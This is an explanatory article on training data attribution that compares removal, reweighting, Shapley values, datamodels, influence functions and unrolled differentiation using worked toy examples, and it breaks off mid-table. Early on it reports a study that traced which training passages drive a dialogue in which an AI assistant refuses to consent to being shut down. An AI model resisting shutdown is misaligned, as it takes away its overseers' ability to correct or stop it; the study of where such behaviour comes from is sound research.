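# How the choice of perturbation changes what data attribution scores mean

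## What a data attribution score is and what must be specified to define it

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to its training data. It usually produces a data attribution score, a number that measures how much one training example affects something the model does. The example is most often a single item, such as a labelled photograph or a web page, but *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also describes scores for single words and for whole collections of text.

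A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The training set is the collection of examples that developers use to adjust the parameters. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For a language model, it is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. Training lowers the average loss over the training set, called the training loss, by following the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss (gradient descent), and a small step along it raises the loss (gradient ascent). The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction and so, near a minimum, how much the loss rises when the parameters move in that direction.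 The query is the input, or the input together with a particular output, for which we want to explain the model's behaviour.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scored training passages for their effect on a short dialogue in which a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down and the assistant refuses. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a crew says goodbye to a ship's computer named Hal. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue but had little to do with its subject. Scores like these are evidence about where a behaviour comes from, which can't be determined from the model's output alone.

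Engineers also use the scores to find mislabelled examples or pick data for the next round of training. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe the general aim as dividing "credit (and blame)" for a model's behaviour among its training examples. Some would like to base payments on that credit, and *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses attribution as a basis for compensating the people who made the data. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that a score alone establishes neither copying nor a right to payment.

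The idea behind data attribution is older than modern machine learning. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studied how a statistical estimate responds to a vanishingly small change in the data. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) deleted one data point, refitted the regression and measured how far the estimate moved. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought these methods to machine learning and used the effect of a small change to approximate the effect of deleting a point.

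The field inherited two ways to perturb a data point, removing it or changing its weight, and current definitions still vary between them. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) directly defines attribution as the change in behaviour after removing an example and retraining. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes it as how much the model's output changes when an example is given more or less weight. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source attribution library, states the goal as the causal effect of each training item. This last phrase is the least specific, because a causal effect is always the effect of a particular intervention, and the phrase leaves the intervention unspecified.

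### The three choices

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "specification" for the full set of choices needed to define a data attribution score, and writes it as $\mathcal{S} = (B, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T})$.

$B$ is the measured behaviour, the single number whose change the score attributes. It may be the loss on the query, a logit (the raw score that the model gives to a possible answer before converting scores into probabilities), or a margin (the lead of one answer over its rivals). The behaviour researchers care about is often discrete, such as whether the model picks the wrong answer, and so has no useful gradient. They therefore measure a stand-in, usually the loss on the query, and Li and colleagues complain that people seldom check whether it captures the behaviour in question. In a long response, for example, the one word that gives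 the answer may barely affect the loss averaged over all the words. If training involves no randomness, replacing a measured behaviour with a strictly increasing function of it changes the scores but not the ranking of the examples.

$\mathcal{P}$ is the perturbation, the change made to an example's role in training (Li and colleagues call it an "intervention"). One can remove the example, count it twice, give it a little more weight in the average, or rewrite it. Koh and Liang treat rewriting as moving weight from the old version to the new one.

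The counterfactual training process $\mathcal{T}$ is the procedure that turns the perturbed data into a perturbed model. It can retrain from scratch, or it can start from the existing model and either re-optimise it locally or take a single gradient step. Removing the same example can therefore produce different models, depending on the procedure.

With all three fixed, Li and colleagues define the influence of training example $k$ on query $q$ as

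$$\text{influence of } k \text{ on } q \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,B(q;\theta'_k) - B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})\,\big].$$

Here $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ denotes the parameters of the actual model, trained on the full dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta'_k$ denotes the parameters that process $\mathcal{T}$ produces after example $k$ is perturbed. The score is the behaviour measured after the perturbation minus the behaviour measured before it. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in training, which usually starts from random parameters and visits the data in random order.

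If $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ is one particular trained model and the average is over retraining runs with fresh random numbers, the formula can return a non-zero value even when the perturbation does nothing, because that model differs from the average run. The offset is the same for every example, so it doesn't change the ranking, but a score of zero no longer means "no effect". Averaging the baseline over runs too, or holding the random numbers fixed, ensures that a perturbation with no effect scores zero.

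### Estimands and estimators

The quantity in the formula is an estimand, the exact quantity that a specification defines, whether or not it is practical to compute. Estimands are often impractical to compute. For example, leave-one-out (LOO), the change in behaviour when one example is removed and the model is retrained, requires one retraining for every example scored. An estimator is a method that approximates the estimand with less computation, and its approximation error is the difference between its result and the estimand.

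*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls this separation of the target from its approximation a major lesson of recent attribution work. It matters whenever two methods disagree, because both may be exactly right if they have different estimands. If they have the same estimand, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. Li and colleagues ran experiments to distinguish these cases, and they sort the common methods by the specification each implies.

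| Method | Measured behaviour | Perturbation | Counterfactual training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Model's output on the query | Add an auxiliary loss for the example | One update step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | One update step |
| Trajectory methods | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | Effects accumulated along the training run |
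| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Give the example infinitesimally more weight | Re-optimise near the trained model |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour on the query | Remove the example | Retrain |

Feature similarity is unusual among these scores because its calculation doesn't involve training. It compares the model's internal description of the query, a list of numbers $\phi(q)$, with its description of the training input, $\phi(x_k)$, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Li and colleagues nevertheless show that the score is proportional to the effect of a particular training step. If we freeze the features, train only a final linear layer on top of them, and take one step of size $\eta$ that increases the output on $x_k$, the output on the query changes by $\eta\langle\phi(q),\phi(x_k)\rangle$, which is the similarity score times the step size.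 This construction seems a little contrived, but it exposes a limitation of the score. It doesn't use the training example's label, so a photograph of a cat gets the same score whether it is labeled "cat" or "dog".

The three methods in the middle rows do use the label, through the gradient of the training loss $\ell(z_k;\theta)$ on example $z_k$. For a small increase in the example's weight, gradient similarity and influence functions both predict a change in behaviour proportional to

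$$-\nabla_\theta B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})^\top\, \mathcal{R}\; \nabla_\theta \ell(z_k;\theta_{\mathcal{D}}),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ describes how the parameters respond under the chosen process. For a single gradient step, $\mathcal{R}$ is just the step size, and the score comes down to whether the two gradients point the same way. For re-optimisation near the trained model, $\mathcal{R}$ is the inverse of the Hessian, so the parameters move further in directions where the training loss is flat. Trajectory methods add up such interactions over checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, or follow the perturbation forward through the later updates.

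The entries under "measured behaviour" are conventions more than requirements. Influence functions work equally well with a logit or a margin, as long as the chosen number has a gradient.

### Which way is positive

Researchers have not agreed on what the sign of a score means. For Li and colleagues, a positive score means that the perturbation raises $B$, so an example that supports a behaviour gets a negative score when it is removed and a positive one when it is given extra weight. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, take the loss on a test example as the behaviour and use a positive score to mean that a training example is harmful. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign of the same derivative, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the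 model's confidence in its prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd give positive scores only to examples that improve some measure of quality.

From here on, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the measured behaviour $B$. For removal, the score is therefore the change in $B$ with its sign flipped, so if deleting an example lowers $B$ by 2, its score is +2. A positive score is desirable when $B$ is the logit of the correct answer, but not when $B$ is the loss.

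### Three numbers and four answers

A very small model illustrates this. The model is one number, $t$, and the training set is the numbers 0, 3 and 9. The loss on a data point $x$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(t-x)^2$. Training minimises the average of the three losses, which gives $t = 4$, the mean of the data. The gradient of the loss on $x$ is $t - x$, and the Hessian of the average loss is 1. The measured behaviour is $t$ itself, and the training example of interest is 9.

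| What happens to the example 9 | Resulting $t$ | Change in $t$ | Score, with positive meaning that more weight raises $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it and refit | 1.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Estimate its removal along a straight line | 2.33 | −1.67 | +1.67 |
| Add a second copy and refit | 5.25 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Take one gradient-ascent step of size 0.1 on its loss | 3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Removal leaves 0 and 3, whose mean is 1.5. A second copy gives 0, 3, 9 and 9, whose mean is 5.25. The straight-line estimate takes slightly more work. Add an extra weight $\epsilon$ on the loss of 9 to the training objective, and the minimum moves to

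$$t(\epsilon) = \frac{4 + 9\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}, \qquad\text{a change of}\qquad \frac{5\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this curve has slope 5, which is the influence function. Koh and Liang's formula gives the same value without solving for the curve, since minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient is $-1 \times (4-9) = 5$. Each of the three examples has weight one third in the average, so removal corresponds to $\epsilon = -\tfrac13$, and the slope predicts a change of $5 \times (-\tfrac13) = -1.67$.

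The true change is larger because removing 9 also shrinks the denominator. The two remaining points supply only two thirds of the original curvature, so $t$ moves further than the slope at the starting point predicts. Adding a copy of 9 increases the curvature, so $t$ moves less than predicted. Grosse and colleagues note that the linear approximation treats adding and removing an example as equal and opposite changes. Here it predicts +1.67 for adding and −1.67 for removing, while the exact changes are +1.25 and −2.5.

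The value −1.67 is exactly the rate at which $t$ responds to the example's weight, scaled to one example's share. If it is used to estimate the effect of removing the example, it is off by a third of the true change. The other three numbers are also correct, each for a different question about the same example in the same model.

The gradient-ascent step is one of the unlearning methods, which optimise a trained model further so that it behaves as if it had never learned some target data. Its result depends on the step size. A step of 0.5 would have given exactly 1.5, the retrained value, but choosing that step size would require already knowing the retrained value.

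With $t$ as the measured behaviour, the four procedures rank the examples in the same order. Each multiplies the difference $x - 4$ by a positive constant (a half, a third, a quarter and a tenth), so 9 always comes first, then 3, then 0. The rankings no longer match when the measured behaviour is the loss on a query. For the query 5, the model at $t = 4$ has a loss of 0.5, and a positive score now means that the example makes this loss worse.

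| Example | Score from exact removal | Score from the rate at zero extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | +0.375 | +1 |
| 9 | −5.625 | −5 |

Both columns are exact, but the most harmful example differs between them. By the rate, it is 0, because slightly reducing the weight on 0 moves $t$ up towards 5 faster than the same reduction for any other point. By removal, it is 3, because deleting 3 cuts the loss for the query at 5 from 0.5 to 0.125, more than deleting any other point would. Deleting 0 leaves the loss unchanged, because $t$ moves from 4 to 6, which is just as far from 5.

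## The case for removal and retraining

A developer who wonders whether a document mattered to a model usually wants to know what the model would have done without it. Leave-one-out takes this question literally. If $B(S)$ is the measured behaviour of a model trained on dataset $S$, the LOO score of example $k$ is

$$B(\mathcal{D}) - B(\mathcal{D}\setminus\{k\}).$$

Removing a document and retraining is close to how people ordinarily talk about causes, which is in terms of absence rather than small changes. We say that a dropped cigarette caused a fire because there would have been no fire without it. Removal is also a change of definite size, while adding "a little more weight" to a document requires a unit. And the developer could really have had the dataset without the document, for instance if the web crawler had skipped that page.

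*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls leave-one-out retraining the "conceptual gold standard". According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers usually justify improved attribution methods by their agreement with targets of this kind.

The other attraction is that anyone with enough computing power can check a claim about removal by experiment. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a check on 1,024 training passages from the WikiText-103 collection. The experimenters picked 50 passages at random, then trained one model on all the data and 50 more that were each missing one of those passages. They trained all 51 models with each of 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. For a given seed, all models started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order. Removing a passage left its batch (the examples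 used for one update) with seven passages instead of eight.

Retraining has to be repeated because removing one example usually changes a model less than changing the random seed does. In a small experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the outputs of models trained without different examples overlapped almost completely, but their averages differed, and an attribution method could predict the differences. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, treats attribution scores as evidence of where credit concentrates and relies on retraining to establish whether the high-scoring data matter.

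### Groups, datamodels and Shapley values

Many questions concern a group of examples $G$, such as everything by one author. Leave-group-out removes the whole group and gives it the score $B(\mathcal{D}) - B(\mathcal{D}\setminus G)$. This is as easy to define as LOO, but there are far more groups than examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) points out that finding the most influential group of a given size is intractable in general, because it requires searching through combinations of examples.

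Datamodels get around this by learning to predict the result of retraining. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, drew random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed share $\alpha$ of the examples, and trained a model on every subset. They then fitted a linear formula for the behaviour on one query,

$$B(S) \approx a_0 + \sum_{k \in S} a_k,$$

with a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero. The coefficient $a_k$ is the score of example $k$. To predict the effect of removing a group, one adds up its coefficients. For the photo collection CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data. The same models serve for every query, so the cost of an additional query is only another linear fit.

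In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, a formula fitted to random halves of the training data closely predicted what happens when a few chosen images are removed from the full dataset, though nothing guarantees that it will. They used the formula to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes models misclassify a given test image. For about half of the test images they examined, the set contained at most 0.4% of the training data, and for a fifth of them it contained fewer than 40 images. They confirmed over 90% of these sets by retraining without them. Changing labels had a stronger effect than deleting images, and 35 mislabelled images were enough to flip half of the predictions. They keep the two perturbations separate because removal identifies the images that the correct prediction depended on, while mislabelling trains the model towards a different answer.

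The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat training examples as the players and the model's performance as the winnings. For a general measured behaviour and $n$ training examples, the value of example $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{D}\setminus\{k\}} \frac{B(S\cup\{k\}) - B(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

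Each term is the marginal effect of $k$, the change in behaviour from adding $k$ to a smaller dataset $S$. The formula averages this effect over all datasets of each size, then over all sizes. LOO uses only the last term, where $S$ is everything except $k$.

The argument for this average, the Shapley value, is that it is provably the only way to assign values to examples that meets four conditions. An example that never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable examples get equal values, values for a sum of two behaviours are the sums of the separate values, and all the values add up to $B(\mathcal{D}) - B(\varnothing)$, the total effect of having the data. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) studies a wider family, the semivalues, which average the same marginal effects but can weight them differently.

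Computing the formula exactly would require training on every subset, and *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that the problem is #P-hard in general. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the result by adding examples one at a time in random order, recording the change each makes, and averaging over many orders. They stop early in each order once further examples make little difference.

They also offer practical evidence against LOO. When they searched three datasets for mislabelled examples, they found them fastest by inspecting the examples with the lowest Shapley values first. LOO worked reasonably well on the logistic regression model but did about as well as random inspection on the other two. This shows that LOO is a poor guide to bad labels in those settings, but not that it mismeasures the effect of removing an example.

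### Two copies of one document

Suppose the training set contains two copies of a document, and either one is enough for the model to show some behaviour. Let $B = 1$ if the behaviour occurs and $B = 0$ otherwise. Removing one copy leaves $B$ at 1, so each copy has a leave-one-out score of 0. Removing both takes $B$ from 1 to 0, so the pair has a leave-group-out score of 1. The Shapley value averages each example's effect on $B$ over all orders in which the examples could be added. The first copy added raises $B$ from 0 to 1, and the second has no effect. Each copy comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of $1/2$.

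The coefficient a datamodel gives copy 1 depends on the size of its random subsets. If a subset contains copy 1, then $B = 1$. If it doesn't, $B = 1$ only when the subset contains copy 2, which happens with probability close to $\alpha$ in a large dataset. The average difference between the two cases is therefore about $1-\alpha$, and this is the coefficient if we ignore the penalty.

| Method | First copy | Second copy | Both copies |
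|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and retraining | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 (sum) |
| Datamodel, subsets with half the data | ½ | ½ | 1 (sum) |
| Datamodel, subsets with three quarters of the data | ¼ | ¼ | ½ (sum) |

As the subsets approach the full dataset, the datamodel score approaches the LOO score of zero. With half-sized subsets, it predicts the joint removal correctly but not the single one. Ilyas and colleagues likewise found in practice that each choice of $\alpha$ predicts some kinds of removal better than others.

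Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse groups of $m$ interchangeable examples in which the presence of any one member is enough to prevent a loss of $\rho$. In a group of two or more, each member has a LOO score of exactly zero but a Shapley value of $\rho/m$. In a toy classification problem in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), only the point that had a cluster to itself had a non-zero LOO score.

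Defenders of removal can accept all of this, because the scores of 0, 0 and 1 are correct. Removing either copy alone has no effect because the other remains, and removing both has an effect of 1. The mistake is treating the sum of the single scores as the effect of the group. Here the sum is 0, which understates the joint effect, but it can also be too high. Starting from a dataset with neither copy, adding either one has an effect of 1, so the sum is 2, although adding both has an effect of only 1. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* corrects for this overlap by adding a term for each pair of examples in the group.

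The Shapley value avoids the zeros, but it divides credit among a group, so each share depends on what else is in the group. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that copying an entire dataset halves the total value of the originals, even though the trained model stays the same. LOO is even more sensitive to copying, since a single copy can reduce a document's score from 1 to 0. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) objects that LOO could therefore leave both owners of duplicated data without a royalty.

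Real language models show a weaker version of the effect. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on questions and answers, including each record in each training set with probability one half. For 100 of the records, the pool also held four near-copies of the answer, each with one word or word fragment replaced. Including a record lowered the model's loss on that same record by an average of 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-copies. Yet the model reproduced the answers with near-copies about five times as well as the unique ones, by a standard measure of text overlap.

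If any one version could fully replace the others, a record would matter only when the other four were absent, which happens in one training set in sixteen. The effect would therefore be about a sixteenth of the effect for unique records. It was actually a third, so near-copies replace each other only partly. Still, a model can strongly memorise a text that has a low removal score, so a low score is no evidence that the model learned little from the text.

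The exact zeros in the two-copies case also depend on the behaviour being all or nothing. Tailor and colleagues still remove examples, but they use entropy and a statistical approximation to the network to measure how much more uncertain the model becomes about the query. In this approximation, the score of a removed group is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variance without it to the variance with it. If the query coincides with the duplicated input, and the initial variance and the noise in each observation are both 1, the variance is 1 with no copies, ½ with one and ⅓ with two. Removing one of the two copies then scores about 0.20, and removing both scores about 0.55. Each copy gets some credit because a second copy still reduces the variance, but the two single scores add up to less than the joint one. These scores have no sign, so they can't show whether an example pushed the answer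 up or down.

### The objection from shared information

*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) treats the zeros as a defect. It argues that LOO removes only the information unique to an example, not the information it shares with others. In the paper's illustration, a regression curve passes through a training point A that has two close neighbours. Removing A and refitting leaves the curve unchanged, so LOO gives A zero influence on the prediction at a nearby test point. The paper calls this result false because A and its neighbours jointly support the prediction.

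They propose to keep every example and change its label. Their method has four steps:

1. Adjust the trained model so that its loss on the query rises while its training loss stays low.
2. Use the adjusted model's predictions as new labels for the training inputs. The result is a baseline dataset, from which the information useful for the query should be missing.
3. Move all the labels gradually from their baseline values back to their real ones, updating the model along the way.
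4. Credit each example with the part of the change in query loss that comes from the movement of its own label.

The credits add up to the difference in query loss between the real model and the baseline model. Two identical copies of an example get equal credit because they have the same input, real label and baseline label. Like the Shapley value, the method divides a total, but it follows one path between two datasets, whereas the Shapley value averages over all subsets.

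Yang and colleagues show that, for squared error, influence functions are a special case that uses the model's own predictions as the baseline labels and takes a single step along the path. Point A scores zero because the model already predicts its label exactly, so the baseline label equals the real one.

The zero is correct if the question is what deleting A would change. Integrated Influence describes a different change, in which every label in the dataset moves at once, and its scores depend on the chosen baseline. For a handwritten 4 that looks like a 9, Yang and colleagues use a baseline that makes the model less confident in "4" to find supporting examples, and another that makes it more confident to find opposing ones. This is useful for explaining why the model answered 4 and not 9, but it loses much of the simplicity that made removal attractive.

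### Predicting a removal without retraining

Unrolled differentiation avoids the cost of retraining by treating the whole training run as one long calculation and asking how its result responds to an example's weight. Suppose training uses plain gradient descent and gives each example a weight $w_i$, normally 1:

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta_s \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch } s} w_i\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\theta_s).$$

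Here $\theta_s$ is the parameters before step $s$ and $\eta_s$ is the step size. Setting $w_k = 0$ makes the run skip example $k$. The final model's behaviour is a function of the example weights, and if training is smooth enough, that function has a derivative. Removal takes $w_k$ from 1 to 0, so the predicted drop in behaviour is the derivative with respect to $w_k$.

The three-number model from the previous section, trained for just two steps, shows what goes into this derivative. Training starts at $t = 0$ and takes two steps of size ½ on the average loss over 0, 3 and 9. The first step takes $t$ to 2 and the second takes it to 3, short of the minimum at 4. In the first step, 9 raises $t$ by 1.5. The second step moves $t$ halfway to the minimum, which halves that increase to 0.75. In the second step, 9 also raises $t$ by another 1.17. The derivative is the sum, 1.92. Rerunning both steps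 without 9, while still dividing by three, gives 0.83 instead of 3, a drop of 2.17. The derivative underestimates this drop for the same reason as the straight-line estimate did.

A large model has too many examples to follow forward one by one, so the calculation runs backwards:

1. Train the model and save enough intermediate states to reconstruct every step.
2. At the end of training, compute how the measured behaviour responds to a small change in each final parameter.
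3. Go back one step. For each example in that step's batch, work out how a change in its weight would have altered the behaviour through this update, and add the result to the example's total.
4. Compute how the behaviour responds to a small change in the parameters before that update, and repeat from step 3 until the start of training.

One backward pass scores every training example for one query. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes these scores exactly, using an algorithm called REPLAY that recomputes intermediate states so that only a few are stored at a time. Each query takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. In tests on an image classifier and on the fine-tuning of language models with up to two billion parameters, the method predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data almost perfectly, and was somewhat less accurate for larger removals.

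The derivative is exact, but the method predicts the effect of a removal by extending a straight line from it, so the predictions get worse as more data are removed. The method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard ones don't. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then exclude whatever the model learned from the data in those steps.

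Ilyas and Engstrom also hold the randomness of training fixed, including the initial parameters and the order of the data. Earlier methods in this line predict how a newly trained model would behave without the example, on average over random starts and orders. Even a perfect method of that kind can't predict an individual run, because runs on identical data differ. With the randomness fixed, the same data always produce the same model, so a score can measure what the example did to this particular model. An example may have changed this model even if it makes no difference on average. Averaging single-model scores over many runs gives the average effect, but the effect on any one run can't be recovered from that average.

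Fixing the order also makes the counterfactual rather specific, because the model trains on the same batches as before with the document missing. A developer who had never collected the document would have shuffled a different dataset and obtained different batches. MAGIC's counterfactual therefore suits questions about an existing model better than questions about a past decision to collect data.

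SOURCE, by Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, gives up exactness to avoid the long backward pass. It divides the training run into a few segments and pretends that within each one the average gradient of the example, $\bar g$, the average Hessian, $\bar H$, and the step size, $\bar\eta$, stay constant. A handful of checkpoints (six in the experiments) is enough to estimate the averages. For a segment of $K$ steps and a dataset of $N$ examples, the example's direct push on the parameters is then approximately

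$$-\frac{1}{N}\,\big(I - e^{-\bar\eta K \bar H}\big)\,\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g.$$

In directions where the loss curves sharply, the exponential is close to zero and the formula becomes the inverse Hessian times the gradient, as in influence functions. In flat directions, training has not converged, and the formula gives roughly the sum of $K$ small gradient steps. The formula therefore depends on how long the model trained, which influence functions ignore because they assume that training reached a minimum.

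Each later segment multiplies the push by its own factor $e^{-\bar\eta K \bar H}$, which shrinks the push almost to zero in sharply curved directions and preserves it in flat ones. These factors let SOURCE score an example from an early training stage even if the model later trained on quite different data, as most language models do. Applying an influence function to the combined data would mean assuming that the final model is optimal for both stages, although it may have forgotten some of the first.

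Bae and colleagues fix only the starting parameters when they derive SOURCE, and they average over the order of the batches. So SOURCE and MAGIC differ in the quantity they approximate as well as in how exactly they approximate it.

### When the model affects its later training data

All the methods so far assume that removing one example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its own actions, because an early reward changes how the system acts and therefore what data it trains on next. It also fails when developers train a language model on its own responses.

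*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes two counterfactuals for such cases. In a replay, the learner gives one recorded event a different weight and then learns from the rest of the recorded data unchanged. In fresh collection (the paper's term is "conditional intervention"), everything up to and including the event stays the same, but the altered learner then acts and gathers new data. A weight of zero means the learner saw the event but did not learn from it. If later data don't depend on the learner, fresh collection gives the same result as replay averaged over the possible later data.

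The paper's main formula separates the two. Let $c$ be a possible continuation, meaning everything that might happen after the event. Let $\dot Q(c)$ be the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes as the event's weight rises, and let $F(c)$ be the final learner's performance after $c$ with the original weights. Then

$$\text{fresh-collection effect} = \text{average replay effect} + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c).$$

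The extra term is large when the event makes very good or very bad continuations more likely. It can also reverse the sign of the score. The paper proves this for a bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. A calculation with the learner's update rule shows one way it can happen.

The rule makes a reward count for more when the learner was unlikely to choose that arm. Suppose the better arm always gives a reward and the worse arm gives one once in a hundred tries. The learner now has about a 1 in 400 chance of choosing the better arm, but a single reward from it would raise that probability to one half. An earlier reward from the worse arm lowered the probability slightly. One round remains, and we want the score of that earlier reward when the measured behaviour is the learner's final expected reward.

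In a replay, lowering the probability further makes any recorded win on the better arm more surprising, so the learner makes a larger update from it. This outweighs the direct harm, and the lucky payout gets a positive score. With fresh collection, the lower probability also makes the win less likely, and the score becomes negative. A small change $\delta$ in the probability changes the final expected reward by about $-0.25\,\delta$ in the replay and $+0.25\,\delta$ with fresh collection.

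More detailed replays can't determine the fresh-collection effect in general, because they don't show how the environment would have responded to a different learner. The paper constructs learning problems that agree on the probability of every continuation, and on the result of replaying every continuation at every weight, but differ in the fresh-collection effect.

We can recover that information when the learner affects the future only through its actions. If we know how it chooses and updates, we can reweight each recorded continuation by how much more or less likely the altered learner would have been to take the same actions. This works only if the original learner had some chance of taking every action sequence the altered one might take. The records are not enough if the learner's state also affects the situations it meets in some unknown way, for example because a chatbot's users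 change what they ask.

The paper also shows that the gap between replay and fresh collection shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the action probabilities stay away from zero and one. The slot-machine example has a learning rate of only about 0.015, but it breaks this condition because the learner has almost stopped trying the better arm.

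## The case for a small change of weight

Removal reduces an example's weight to zero. An influence function measures how fast the model's behaviour changes at the start of that reduction, when the example still has almost its full weight. Much of the appeal is practical, because the calculation needs only the finished model and its training data, with no retraining, and a rate doesn't depend on a choice of step size. Machine learning researchers first valued influence functions as a way to approximate removal with little compute. When the approximation proved poor in neural networks, some argued that the effect of a small change was worth knowing for its own sake.

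### From extra weight to a formula

Let $J(\theta)$ be the training loss, averaged over all $n$ examples, and let $H$ be its Hessian at the trained parameters $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$. Give example $k$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and train to the new minimum:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\,J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z_k;\theta)\,\big].$$

The influence function follows in three steps:

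1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$.
2. This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so we can differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the result is $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_{\mathcal{D}}) = 0$. The parameters therefore move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})$.
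3. The behaviour changes at the rate given by its own gradient times this movement:

$$\left.\frac{dB}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_k;\theta_{\mathcal{D}}).$$

As with the three numbers, a step of $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes a training example. The remaining weights then add up to less than one, but this doesn't matter because rescaling the whole objective doesn't move its minimum. With the sign convention used here, the estimated removal score is the influence function divided by $n$.

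For a model that estimates a mean, like the three-number model, the exact removal effect is $n/(n-1)$ times this estimate. That factor is 1.5 for three data points but about 1.001 for a thousand, so the length of the step is a minor problem when the dataset is large and the model is well-behaved.

The usual derivation assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* calls it a misconception that the formula requires strong convexity. A strict local minimum is enough, although the formula then describes only how that minimum moves.

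Neural networks often don't satisfy even the weaker condition. Where training stops, the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and the Hessian may not be invertible. Practitioners adjust the Hessian in two ways. Damping adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. For the usual losses, this removes any downward curvature.

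Inverting the matrix $H$ exactly is still infeasible for a large model, so practitioners use iterative solvers. They need to solve for $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta B$ only once per query, and can then score each training example by taking the dot product of the result with that example's gradient.

### The mismatch with retraining

Influence functions predict the effect of retraining well for logistic regression, but Basu, Pope and Feizi, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), found that they often predict it poorly for neural networks. The accuracy of the predictions depended on the network's width and depth, the penalty for large parameters, the method for approximating the inverse Hessian, and the query.

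Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that Basu and colleagues saved computation by training the already trained model further without the example, instead of retraining from scratch. So the estimates fitted badly even against a process that starts from the same model.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference between retraining and the computed estimate by dividing it into five parts, changing one thing at a time. We can show all five with the three-number model. Suppose training stopped early at $t = 3$, as in the two-step run of the previous section, and we remove the 9 with damping $\lambda = \tfrac13$.

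| Part | What changes | Resulting $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | Retrain from scratch without 9 | 1.5 |
| Warm-start gap | Start from the trained model instead | 1.5 |
| Proximity gap | Penalise distance from the trained parameters | 2 |
| Non-convergence gap | Penalise changed predictions in place of the training loss | 1 |
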